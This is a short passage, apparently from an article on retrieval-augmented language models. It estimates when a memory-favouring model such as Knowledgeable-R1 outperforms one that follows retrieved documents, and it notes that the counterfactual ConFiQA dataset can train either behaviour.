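which gives f ≈ 0.13. Knowledgeable-R1 is the better choice if more than about one document in eight is wrong, assuming that the documents resemble those in the test. A company searching its own checked manuals may be well below that figure, and a system that searches the open web for disputed facts may be above it.

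These scores come from ConFiQA, a dataset with passages that contradict established facts. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) uses the same dataset to train the opposite behaviour, in which the model follows the supplied passage over its memory, because a model that relies on memory can ignore a document that corrects it. The passages can be used to teach either behaviour, so the developer decides which is right when choosing which answers to reward.
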